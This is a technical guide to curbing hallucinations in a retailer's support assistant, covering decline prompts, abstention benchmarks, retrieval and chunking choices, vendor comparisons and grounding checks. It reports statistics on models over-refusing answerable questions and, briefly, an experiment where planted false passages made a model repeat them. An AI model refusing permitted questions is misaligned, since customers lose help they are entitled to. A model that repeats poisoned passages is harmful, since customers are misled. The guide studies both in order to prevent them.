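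The student discount line covers the case where the search finds nothing about a discount. Answering "we don't offer one" may seem cautious, but it is as unsupported as "it's 10%". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* cautions against turning an absence of evidence into a factual "no". It also advises keeping words like "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions and using decision rules where the model has to use judgment. In the retailer's prompt, the refund rule is close to absolute, while most of the rest is written as "if this, do that".

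Asking a short question is sometimes better than either answering or declining. A customer who writes "How long do I have?" may mean the return period or the guarantee. In such cases, Singh and Okcular (2025), in *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, suggest having the model ask up to three precise clarifying questions or offer two or three labelled interpretations. They also suggest explicitly forbidding the model to invent exact figures when it is uncertain. But the guide's sample prompt for a web research assistant forbids clarifying questions. Using that prompt for a support desk would remove one of the assistant's ways to avoid guessing.

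Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including examples, and finds that examples of what to do work better than examples of what to avoid. It also warns that too many examples can lead the model to imitate them too closely. The retailer should therefore include at least one question that the assistant answers, because if every example ended in a refusal, the model might learn to refuse by default.

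The name of the option to decline also affects how often a model chooses it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice medical questions with an option to decline. On difficult clinical cases with three wrong answers still on the list, GPT-5.2 declined about 50% of the time when the option was "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". The average across 17 models followed the same order. The status field in the retailer's output schema is also a multiple-choice question, although it is used in support conversations rather than medical exams. If the pattern carries over, the model will pick "not in documents" more readily than "needs a person". The retailer can therefore let the model report that the answer is missing and have the software bring in a person.

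The prompt's position in the request can depend on the model. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's main interface places the separate "instructions" field after the conversation. OpenAI recommends putting standing instructions in a developer message at the start instead, which lets its servers reuse the processed text across requests.

### How far models follow the instructions

A system prompt makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but unlike a strict output schema, it can't rule any out. Microsoft warns that hostile users can bypass system messages, and that deployers need to keep evaluating these messages as their models and tools change.

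A small experiment shows how much an instruction to decline can help and how much its effect depends on the model. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 items written for the study, with and without an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The items fell into five groups of ten. In one group, the context contained the answer. In the other four, the context lacked the answer, gave two contradictory answers, covered only a related topic, or came with a demand for a confident reply.

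| Model | Answered when it should have declined, no instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% |

Items with contradictory sources caused the most trouble. GPT-4o-mini picked a side on all ten of them without the instruction and declined all ten with it. With the instruction, both GPT-4o models also declined one of the ten answerable items, but with so few items the true rate could be much lower or higher than 10%.

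In a second test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 general questions with an empty context and the same instruction. The two GPT-4o models declined every question, but GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62, so the retailer can expect the same prompt to work differently on a cheaper model. Hintsanen also reports that none of the models declined without the instruction, but this means little because the test counted a reply as a refusal only if it began with "abstain".

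Documents in a real support desk have subtler faults than an empty context. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, took questions that leading models could answer from the supplied documents and altered the question or the documents in one of six ways. The examples here are the retailer's:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The customer asks about "the Oslo", which is both a sofa and a table |
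| Contradiction | The returns page gives 30 days and the help page gives 14 |
| Missing information | The delivery terms don't mention islands |
| False premise | The customer asks how to claim the 90-day right for first-time buyers |
| Wrong level of detail | The customer asks for the average delivery time in a city, and the documents record two deliveries |
| Opinion or prediction | The customer asks which of two sofas is more beautiful, and the documents give their sizes |

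Each flaw came in mild, moderate and severe versions. A mild flaw left the question answerable, and a model passed by answering it. With a moderate or severe flaw, the model had to decline and name the right kind of flaw. The best model on single documents, Claude Sonnet 4, managed this 73.0% of the time. With several documents, which is closer to what a search returns, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. This scoring is stricter than the retailer needs, since an assistant that declines for the wrong reason still avoids a false promise. But the reason matters if the assistant has to choose between asking a question and calling a colleague.

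Neither larger models nor models with more room to reason did better at this. Muhamed and colleagues also had the models rate their confidence. More than 73% of the replies had the highest rating, although accuracy was between 40% and 69%. A model that nearly always reports high confidence will pass an 85% threshold even when it should decline. The stronger prompt therefore combines the threshold with conditions that the model can check against the text, such as whether a passage states the refund rule.

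For long documents, Anthropic suggests the stricter condition that the model copy out relevant quotations before it answers and report when it finds none. *MuninAI* (2026), a question-answering system for research groups, goes further and doesn't let the model answer without a supporting sentence. Its developers had found that an ordinary retrieval system still answered when the retrieved text was insufficient. Requiring quotations makes the model look for evidence, but it may still choose a sentence that doesn't support the answer.

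All the models in RefusalBench date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer work doesn't yet show how well current models follow an instruction to decline. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) covers ten later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, but it tests them without an instruction to refuse, so it measures their default behavior rather than the effect of a prompt. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that prompting small models to abstain fails when the context is misleading. *MARO* cites other research in which adding search made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. A passage on roughly the right topic can apparently lead a model to answer, and the retailer's search will find one for many of the 800 open questions.

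### What over-refusal costs

In RefusalBench's single-document tests, GPT-4o refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, though it looked like the safest model because it failed to decline only 4.3% of the time when it should have. A deployer who counted only false answers would have missed the unnecessary refusals. The questions it wrongly refused contained small flaws that a competent model could resolve, so the refusal rate would probably be lower on a clean returns page.

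The prompt can make a model decline too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test that lets models use their own knowledge as well as retrieved text, tried RefusalBench's instruction to answer only from the context. Models then declined many questions that they could have answered. Declining would be right for questions about the retailer's refund rules, since the model's own knowledge of return periods comes from other shops, but it would needlessly turn away a customer who asks how to clean oak. The retailer could relax the instruction for general care questions and keep it for policies, prices and guarantees.

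By the threshold formula, if a hand-off costs $2, replacing a wrong answer with a hand-off saves $34, while replacing a correct answer with one costs $6. A stricter prompt therefore saves money if it causes fewer than 5.7 unnecessary refusals for each wrong answer it prevents. Whether it does depends heavily on how much the model guessed before.

Suppose a strict prompt stops every wrong answer to the 800 open questions, but also makes the assistant decline 10% of the other 9,200. Those 920 refusals cost $5,520 a month. If the model has GPT-6.2 Astra's guess rate on the AA-Omniscience test, the prompt prevents 472 wrong answers and saves $16,048, for a net gain of $10,528. With Gemini 4 Argon's rate, it prevents only 32 wrong answers and saves $1,088, so the retailer loses more than $4,400 a month. If the prompt made the assistant decline 60% of the other 9,200 questions, it would lose money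 with either model. A cautious model needs a less strict prompt, and a prompt written for one model may be wrong for its replacement.

The $2 is the least certain number in this calculation, but a recent experiment suggests that it shouldn't be zero. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with replies that were correct, false or refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and they preferred correct answers to false ones and false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Bare refusals scored about 1.2.

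Giving a reason for a refusal made participants more satisfied with it, but only when refusals were rare. Among participants who saw two refusals in 18 replies, adding that the system had found too little relevant information, or conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Among those who saw four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference small enough to be chance. The retailer's fixed sentence gives a reason, so how often customers see it matters. An assistant that declined only the 800 open questions would refuse 8% of the time, slightly below the experiment's lower rate of 11%. If it also declined 15% of the answerable questions, it would refuse about 22% of the time, which matches the higher rate.

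Nahar and colleagues also wondered whether people would see an occasional refusal as a sign of care and trust the other answers more, but they found no such effect. The participants had nothing at stake, however. A customer who is wrongly told they have 90 days to return an item will be pleased with the answer until the retailer rejects the return, and a rating collected at the end of the chat would capture only that initial satisfaction. Tuning the prompt to raise those ratings would reward the assistant for guessing, much as accuracy tests do.

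When an assistant declines too much, Microsoft advises removing constraints that don't apply and explicitly describing the help it may give. For the retailer, the added line could say that the assistant may explain delivery terms, work out deadlines and compare product sizes. The hand-off to a colleague should soften the remaining refusals. Participants in the experiment got nothing after a refusal, but the retailer's customer gets a reply from the colleague, so $2 may be too high if the colleague is quick and too low if the email takes a week.

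## Grounding answers in the deployer's own documents

The retailer's stricter prompt allows the model to take facts only from the passages supplied with each question, so what customers read now depends mostly on those passages. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial retrieval systems with a model that had no documents. Retrieval cut wrong answers from about 56% of questions to 2–3%. But one of the systems still answered 98% of the questions that the documents did not answer.

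To set up retrieval grounding, the retailer cleans its documents, splits them into passages and indexes them before any customer writes. For each question, its software searches the index, sometimes reorders the results, and puts the best few passages in the prompt. The model then answers from those passages, ideally with citations. Some providers sell all these steps as one product that needs only the files but gives the retailer fewer settings to adjust. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to repair later because a passage lost in splitting or search never reaches the model.

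### Cleaning, dating and splitting the documents

Cleaning removes menus, cookie notices and other text that isn't content, and keeps tables understandable as plain text. Suppose a varnish's product sheet has a table with the column headings "water", "coffee" and "wine". If the software drops the headings, the model receives "yes, yes, no" with nothing to show which liquid each word refers to.

Each document also needs a record of when it took effect, when it expires, and which countries and products it covers. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real source supports a legal claim only if it has authority for the right jurisdiction and date, among other conditions. Likewise, a shop's returns rule for outlet stores in Ireland doesn't govern a sofa bought online in France, however similar the wording. If the index holds these details,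 the software can exclude passages that don't apply before it compares any text.

The retailer should also control who can add documents. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, took 30 questions that a small model had answered correctly from its documents and added five false passages about each. The model then answered none of the 30 correctly, and 14 of its replies gave the planted answer. A retailer could cause the same problem by indexing customer reviews alongside its policies, since the model would treat a reviewer's "they gave me 90 days" like any other passage.

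The search compares each question with passages rather than whole documents, so the retailer has to decide where to split each document. Suppose the returns page allows 30 days for returns and the next sentence excludes made-to-order sofas. If the split falls between them, the search may return the rule without its exception, and the model will use that passage to tell a customer that they can return a sofa the retailer won't take back.

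Splitting can also lose text. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test system that discarded fragments of 20 tokens or fewer. For each passage size, the researchers recorded whether the answer was still in the remaining text before the search began. A line such as "Outlet items: no returns" would be short enough to be discarded.

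*A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani and Moslonka, 2026) compared passage sizes from 50 to 500 tokens on questions about Wikipedia. Splitting documents at the ends of sentences worked better than splitting them at a fixed number of tokens. It also matched a more computationally intensive method that groups sentences by meaning, as long as the prompt held no more than about 5,000 tokens of passages. Repeating the last 20% of each passage at the start of the next, a common precaution, produced 25% more passages to store and no measurable gain.

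The recommended passage length is 150 to 300 tokens. Longer passages keep more rules together with their exceptions, but fewer of them fit in the prompt, and in this test they made the model say more often that it had no answer. A returns policy can state a rule and give its exception two sentences later, which Wikipedia articles rarely do. The retailer can use the recommended length for care guides, but it should keep each policy rule in one passage with its exceptions and heading, even if that passage runs to 400 tokens.

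### Searching and reranking

There are two main ways to search. A keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question and gives more weight to rare words. An embedding search uses a small model to turn each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It turns the question into a list too, and compares the question's list *q* with each passage's list *d*:

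similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

An embedding search measures the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, treated as directions in space. The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. A customer's question, "Can I send my couch back?", shares no important word with a page headed "Returning sofas", so a keyword search could miss the page, while an embedding search should find it. For a product code, a keyword search is safer because an embedding search may return the sheet for a similar product.

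Neither type of search is reliably better. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, combined both with four models and asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. These are the shares of answers with at least one unsupported claim for two of the models:

| Model and documents | Keyword search | Embedding search |
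|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GDPR | 30.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5, GDPR | 20.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4, civil code | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5, civil code | 8.3% | 22.0% |

GPT-4 did better with the embedding search and GPT-5 with the keyword search. But when a legal expert wrote 142 new questions about the same laws, GPT-5 also did better with the embedding search. The retailer can run both searches and merge the results, but it has to test the combination on its own questions with the model it plans to use.

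A reranker is a second program that reads the question alongside each of the search's top results, perhaps 50 of them, and reorders them. It could move the sofa returns page above a page about returning lamps, but it cannot add a page that the search missed. *A Systems-Level Analysis* found that reranking had little measurable effect in its setup, possibly because the reranker relied on nearly the same signal as the search and only a few passages reached the model. A reranker adds cost and delay to every question, so the retailer should first check how often the right passage appears in the top 50 but not in the top few.

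Some questions need more than one search. For example, a customer asks about returning a sofa from the outlet sale, and the returns page refers outlet buyers to separate terms. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of retrieval methods, explains that a system that searches only once depends on the customer's wording and cannot correct a poor result. In agentic retrieval, the model itself decides what to search for, reads the results, and searches again or stops, up to a set number of rounds. The model could therefore follow the reference to the outlet terms. But errors can build up from round to round. If the customer calls the sofa "the Oslo" and the model takes that to mean a table of the same name, all its later searches will look for table rules.

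### How many passages to supply

The model may miss the answer if it is given too few passages and pick up the wrong one if it is given too many. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis gave a small model one, three or five passages per question. It answered 45% of the answerable questions correctly with one passage, 75% with three and 52% with five. The right passage was among the top three for 98% of the questions, and this share did not rise with five, so the two extra passages distracted the model without adding any new answers.

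Bennani and Moslonka used a somewhat larger model, and its answers stayed good until the passages totalled about 2,500 tokens, or ten passages of 250 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, the quality score was 4–5% lower. The leading hosted models can probably handle more text than either of these small ones. Three to ten passages is a reasonable starting point for the retailer's own tests.

The amount of text also affects how often the model declines to answer. Bennani and Moslonka told their model to write "NONE" if the passages were insufficient. It did so for about 30% of questions when given 500 tokens of passages and about 11% when given 10,000. Some of this drop must be appropriate, because a longer text is more likely to contain the answer. But a longer text also contains more material that seems relevant without answering the question, which could lead the model to answer when it should decline.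 The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Since many models can read hundreds of pages at once, the retailer could skip the search and put all its documents in every prompt. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested this with 35 models with public weights. A program generated the documents from an invented database, so the models could not answer from memory. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere, and others were about details that a particular document omitted. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model made up an answer to 1.19% of these questions, and other strong models did so for 5–7%. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested made up answers to more than 10%.

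Roig works for Kamiwaza, an AI vendor, and did not test the leading closed models, which may do better. Still, this test is closer to how a business would use a model with its private documents than tests on public facts are. The results also show that finding facts and admitting when they are missing are separate skills. Qwen3 235B got about 90% of all questions right at 32,000 tokens, yet made up answers to more than 20% of the questions that had no answer. A higher temperature reduced fabrication for most of the models, which is another reason not to rely on a temperature of zero.

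### When the search finds nothing relevant

An embedding search returns the nearest passages even when none is relevant. If a customer asks whether the retailer repairs bicycles, the search might return the page on assembly tools. It can return nothing only if the retailer sets a minimum relevance score and discards every passage below it.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested a minimum similarity between a question and the best-matching passage. They set it at 0.50 so that about 90% of answerable questions would pass. The best passage scored 0.60 on average for answerable questions, 0.44 for questions on subjects outside the documents, and 0.56 for questions on a covered subject whose answer was missing. On questions not used to set the minimum, it stopped 88% of those on outside subjects but only 28% of those on covered subjects whose answer was missing. The score measures whether a passage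 is on the same topic as the question, not whether it contains the answer, so a question about wine stains is close to a varnish's product sheet even if the sheet doesn't mention wine.

Suppose that all 800 of the retailer's open questions concern covered subjects. At these rates, the minimum would stop 224 of them, along with about 9% of the 9,200 answerable questions, or 828. If each unnecessary hand-off costs $6 and each wrong answer prevented saves $34, the minimum would have to prevent 147 wrong answers to pay for itself. It would do so only if the model would otherwise have answered about two thirds of the 224 questions wrongly. If the model usually declines such questions anyway, the retailer would do better with a lower minimum that removes only the bicycle questions. The scale also differs between embedding models, so the retailer could not reuse the 0.50 minimum with a different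 one.

If no passage reaches the minimum, the software should send the customer the fixed refusal sentence and pass the question to a colleague. It should not call the model, which might answer from memory.

### Three commercial systems compared

Do Rosario and colleagues took 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and collected one web document for each. They uploaded the same documents to retrieval products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, and asked each system every question three times. As a baseline, GPT-5.4 answered the same questions without documents. Three models from different developers graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and all three agreed on 98.9% of the grades.

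The researchers found that 18 documents did not contain the answer to the question paired with them. They kept those 18 as knowledge-gap questions, which a system should decline to answer. They put each one to every system three times, for 54 trials per system.

| System | Correct | Declined | Correct when it answered | Knowledge-gap questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% (12 of 54) |
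| Google (Gemini 3 Flash) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% (53 of 54) |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% (9 of 54) |
| No documents (GPT-5.4) | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Not applicable |

The three systems were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they behaved differently when the documents did not support an answer. Google's system answered nearly every question, including those it should have declined, so a buyer who looked only at the share of correct answers would choose it.

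At these rates, the retailer's 800 open questions would produce about 133 ungrounded answers a month with CustomGPT.ai's system, 178 with OpenAI's and 785 with Google's. Some would be true. In the test, 33 of the 53 answers that Google's system gave to knowledge-gap questions were correct, because the facts were public and the model had learned them. No model is likely to have learned whether this retailer delivers to a particular island. This is why do Rosario and colleagues expect more fabrication on private documents, though they did not test any.

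They also gave each system a net score with a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, counting any answer to a knowledge-gap question as wrong. OpenAI's system came first at every penalty tested, from 1 to 9. Google's was second at a penalty of 1 and last of the three at 9. It tied with CustomGPT.ai's at about 5.6, close to the retailer's own penalty of 5.7. At that penalty, a system that declines too often scores about the same as one that hardly ever declines.

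The difference seems to come from how the products handle weak search results. CustomGPT.ai's system declined to answer 289 times when the documents did contain the answer, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no sources. Google's search attached passages to nearly every question, and the system answered. Do Rosario and colleagues describe these as opposite policies rather than defects. The retailer should ask a vendor what its system does when the search finds nothing, and whether the retailer can change that.

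All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai and so have a commercial interest in the results, though they published their logs and their product did not come first. The 18 knowledge-gap questions arose by accident from the contents of the document collection, and with so few questions, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval is 13–35% for OpenAI's system and 9–29% for CustomGPT.ai's, so the test doesn't show which of the two is more careful. The gap between them and Google's system is far too large to be due to chance.

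The prompts also differed. OpenAI's and Google's systems were told to rely on the documents and given wording for declining to answer. CustomGPT.ai's system received neither because its platform doesn't accept a system message with a request. Even with these instructions, Google's system answered 53 of 54 knowledge-gap questions, but it ran on a small model with minimal reasoning, and Google has since released newer models. The rates are for these configurations and may not hold for the companies' current products.

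The systems differed even more in price than in caution. A question cost $0.0018 with Google's system, $0.047 with OpenAI's and $0.10 with CustomGPT.ai's. For the retailer's 10,000 questions a month, that comes to about $18, $470 and $1,000. The typical wait was 7 to 12 seconds, compared with 3 seconds without retrieval.

### Passages that do not settle the question

An attached source doesn't show that an answer is right. Excluding the knowledge-gap questions, CustomGPT.ai's system gave 64 wrong answers in three rounds and Google's gave 70. The search had supplied sources for 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and all of Google's. Often the passages it finds are about the right subject but don't answer the question.

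*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at Google, defines passages as sufficient for a question if a plausible answer follows from the information in them. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if another passage mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient. The definition doesn't require the passages to be true, so last year's returns page, which gives 60 days, is sufficient for the sofa question.

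The researchers used a model to sort about 1,450 questions by this definition, after checking that it agreed with human labels 93% of the time on 115 examples. They then compared how often leading models of the time declined:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

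Models should decline less often when the retrieved passages contain the answer. But they gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient. Even with sufficient passages, they usually answered wrongly more often than they declined, so a perfect search would not have removed all the errors.

A deployer can have a model first judge whether the passages are sufficient, and decline to answer when they are not. Joren and colleagues advise against doing this for every question, because models still answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient passages correctly, sometimes from training and sometimes by guessing right on a yes-or-no question. The researchers instead combined the judgment with the model's own confidence to predict which answers would be wrong, and withheld those. Among the remaining answers, the share of correct ones rose by 2–10%. The retailer could use this method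 for questions about cleaning oak. For refunds, it is better to decline whenever the passages are insufficient, because the retailer's prompt demands a passage that states the rule and nothing is lost by withholding a lucky guess.

Newer models still often choose the nearest match when the right one is missing. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave six models excerpts from American court opinions and asked which of five statements described the ruling that the court had cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case. Although the models could answer "none", they picked a wrong statement on 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of these questions. Most of the models were inexpensive and ran at low reasoning settings, but many support assistants use such models to save money.

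The wrong answer may even be copied word for word from the source. In Feretzakis and Papaspyridis' test, the largest model gave 23 substantive answers to questions whose subjects were covered in the passages but whose answers were not, and the wording of 22 of them appeared in the passages. The retailer's customer might ask how long the guarantee on the Oslo's cushions lasts. The product sheet gives ten years for the frame and doesn't mention the cushions. If the model replies "ten years", it has copied the frame's guarantee.

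False assumptions in the question have a similar effect. On the expert-written GDPR questions, all six systems that Das and colleagues tested made unsupported claims more often when the question contained a false premise than when it was a general question. The worst did so in 54% of its answers to false-premise questions. Suppose a customer asks how to claim a 90-day return right for first-time buyers, and no such right exists. The search will retrieve the returns page, and the model can then present the ordinary return procedure as the way to claim that right.

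### Outdated and conflicting documents

If last year's returns page is still in the index, it will score almost the same as the current one, because the two differ by little more than a number. If the model receives both pages, the prompt's rule on contradictions should lead it to decline to answer. If it receives only the old page, nothing indicates that the page is out of date, so the retailer should delete it as soon as the new one takes effect. If staff still need the old page for earlier orders, the software can filter pages by purchase date.

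Deleting the page may not be enough, since other documents can repeat the old rule. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI answered with a legal test that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it linked to was still valid but described the older ruling, and the tool repeated that description as current law. A blog post about the retailer's "60-day promise" could cause the same error long after the policy page has changed. Whenever a policy changes, someone should search all the documents for the old figure.

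*Hallucination-Free?* reports that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The paper suggests that the software may have written the statement first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, the filter removed the link that would have let a lawyer spot the error but left the error in the answer. A retailer that blocks links to expired pages should also block sentences based on those pages.

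### Citations that do not support their sentence

To show an assistant's sources, the software can list the passages that the search supplied, or the model can mark which passage supports each sentence. A list shows only what the model could have read. Marks are more useful, but the model writes them, so they can be wrong like anything else it writes. The smallest model in Feretzakis and Papaspyridis' test answered 30% of all questions with a citation mark and no text. Products also differ in what they report. Responses from CustomGPT.ai's and Google's systems showed whether they had used sources, but Do Rosario and colleagues found no comparable public field in OpenAI's. The retailer needs a record of whether the system used sources when it investigates a complaint.

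Legal research tools have the longest public record of false citations. *Hallucination-Free?* tested three of them on about 200 questions in spring 2024 and counted an answer as an error if it was false or if its source did not support it.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete or declined | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

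All three made fewer errors than GPT-4 did without documents. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, about 350 words on average, which gave it more chances to be wrong. In some answers it reported the opposite of what a court had decided. In another it presented a company's announcement, which the court had only described, as the court's ruling. A support assistant using a complaint log could similarly present a customer's demand as something the retailer had agreed to.

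LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* advises reading these figures with caution because they describe older products. A later comparison by the testing company Vals AI doesn't update them, because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, did not take part, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). In that comparison, three smaller legal tools answered 79–81% of 210 questions accurately, ChatGPT 80% and lawyers 71%. The legal tools scored 76% for the quality of their sources and ChatGPT 70%. Specialised databases therefore improved the citations but hardly changed how often the answers were right.

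Other evidence suggests that false citations remain common, though it includes no error rate for the current products. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. Demir refers to a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications, 933 of which involved a real source cited for something it did not support. In the systems that Das and colleagues built, 8% to 48% of answers to the main set of questions contained an unsupported claim. Most of these answers had only one, which is easy to overlook among several correct claims.

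The retailer can make citations easier to check by having the model return the passage number and the exact words it relies on for each claim about a policy. Ordinary software can then confirm that the words appear in that passage and show the customer the page's title and date. This catches invented quotations and wrong passage numbers. It would still miss the mistaken ten-year guarantee for the cushions, because the product sheet does contain the words "ten years". To catch that error, a person or a second program has to read the question, the passage and the answer together.

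## Checking each answer before the user sees it

Matching quotations word for word can't catch the mistaken cushion guarantee. A grounding check, often itself a language model, instead compares the meaning of the reply with that of the passages. It makes mistakes too, and sometimes blocks more good answers than bad ones.

### How Amazon's grounding check works

Deployers can attach a grounding check to models hosted on Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud company, AWS. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* lists the check's inputs as the source, the user's query and the model's reply. The check returns two scores. The grounding score drops if the reply contradicts the source or adds anything to it, and the relevance score drops if the reply doesn't address the query. The deployer sets a threshold for each score between 0 and 0.99, since a threshold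 of 1 would block everything. If either score is below its threshold, the software replaces the reply with a fixed message or, if the deployer has chosen only to flag such replies, sends it anyway and records the result.

AWS gives the example of a bank whose source text contains five facts. Opening a checking account is free, keeping one costs $10 a month, international transfers cost 1%, domestic transfers are free, and the charge for late credit card payments is 23.99%.

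| Question | Reply | Grounded? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the fees for a checking account? | $10 a month, free to open, free domestic transfers, 1% on international ones | Yes | Yes |
| What is the transaction charge for a credit card? | 23.99% | No | Yes |
| What does using a checking account cost? | The late fee for a credit card is 23.99% | Yes | No |
| What does using a checking account cost? | A brokerage account costs $0.50 per trade | No | No |

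The reply about credit card transactions contains the same error as the cushion guarantee, a number that appears in the source but refers to something else. The relevance score detects a different fault, such as answering a question about a sofa with a true statement about returning lamps. The software processes a reply in chunks and counts the whole reply as relevant if any one chunk is, so irrelevant statements can get through.

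The source has to include everything the reply may draw on. If the retailer submits only the returns page, "we delivered your sofa 42 days ago" counts as new information, because the delivery date came from the order system. The check also evaluates all the source texts together. If last year's returns page is among them, a reply that states its 60-day limit may pass even though the limit is now 30 days.

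Amazon offers the check in two tiers. The default Classic tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. That could penalise the retailer's assistant for working out a return deadline, as its prompt allows, or for adding a polite sentence. The Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversation, and scores different wordings of the same answer more consistently. For assistants that reason or converse, AWS suggests starting with thresholds of 0.7. To use Standard, the retailer must let Amazon process requests in other regions, which may conflict with promises about where customer data stays.

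The same reply can get different scores in the two tiers, so a threshold chosen for one may be wrong for the other. A developer can accidentally switch the check back to Classic by leaving out the tier setting when editing the check's configuration.

The retailer also can't copy the 85% answer threshold from its system prompt into this setting, because AWS doesn't present the grounding score as the probability that a reply is true. The retailer has to choose the threshold by looking at the scores of replies its staff have already judged. Flagging replies without blocking them helps here, because it collects scores while customers continue to get replies.

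The check accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text, 1,000 of query and 5,000 of reply. Ten passages of 250 tokens come to roughly 10,000 characters, so the source limit rarely matters, but an angry customer can easily exceed the query limit. The retailer's software could have a model condense the message to one question, though the model might drop a detail that the answer depends on. The software should also skip the check when the assistant declines to answer, since "I can't confirm that from our documents" needs no support from a passage and might score too low.

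### Text that is already on the screen

Many assistants stream their replies, showing the words as the model produces them. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which the software checks each portion before showing it. However, the software can't judge a reply irrelevant until it has seen all of it, and AWS warns that a user may receive an entire irrelevant reply before the check flags it.

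OpenAI's guardrail software can show replies faster by streaming text while the output checks run, but OpenAI warns that prohibited content may briefly appear. The software does not stream replies by default, and the retailer should not stream them either. Support replies are short, so customers would wait only a few seconds for the full text. With streaming, a customer may take a screenshot of "Yes, you can return the sofa" before the software removes it.

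### What Microsoft's and Google's checks return

Microsoft's groundedness check returns a verdict, not a score, so the deployer has no threshold to set. According to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a fast mode reports only whether the reply is grounded, and a slower one explains which parts are not. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live use and the slower one for debugging. The deployer also selects a domain (medical or generic) and a task (summarising or answering questions). Microsoft has optimised the check for English only. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists the check as a preview feature and gives a minimum query length of three words.

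Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a check that evaluates each sentence separately and treats the whole sentence as unsupported if any part of it is. For example, if the source names Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as the stars of *Titanic*, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation. The software skips sentences that need no support, such as "Here is what I found." Google says the delay is under half a second.

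The overall score, from 0 to 1, approximates the share of claims that the sources support. In the Brad Pitt example, a correct sentence about the director precedes the false one, and the reply scores 0.54. A reply with nine correct sentences and one that invents a right to a refund would score about 0.9. The retailer should turn on the optional per-sentence score and block the reply if any sentence about a refund scores too low. A separate setting, the citation threshold, controls how strong the evidence for a citation must be. Its default is 0.6, and raising it gives fewer but stronger citations.

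Even then, a citation can be wrong. In an example from Google's guide, the citation for "It was released in 1997" points to a text that gives the year the ship sank but not the year the film was released.

| Check | Result | Maximum source text | Maximum reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Grounding and relevance scores, with blocking or flagging | 100,000 characters | 5,000 characters |
| Microsoft | Grounded or ungrounded, with optional reasons and correction | 55,000 characters | 7,500 characters |
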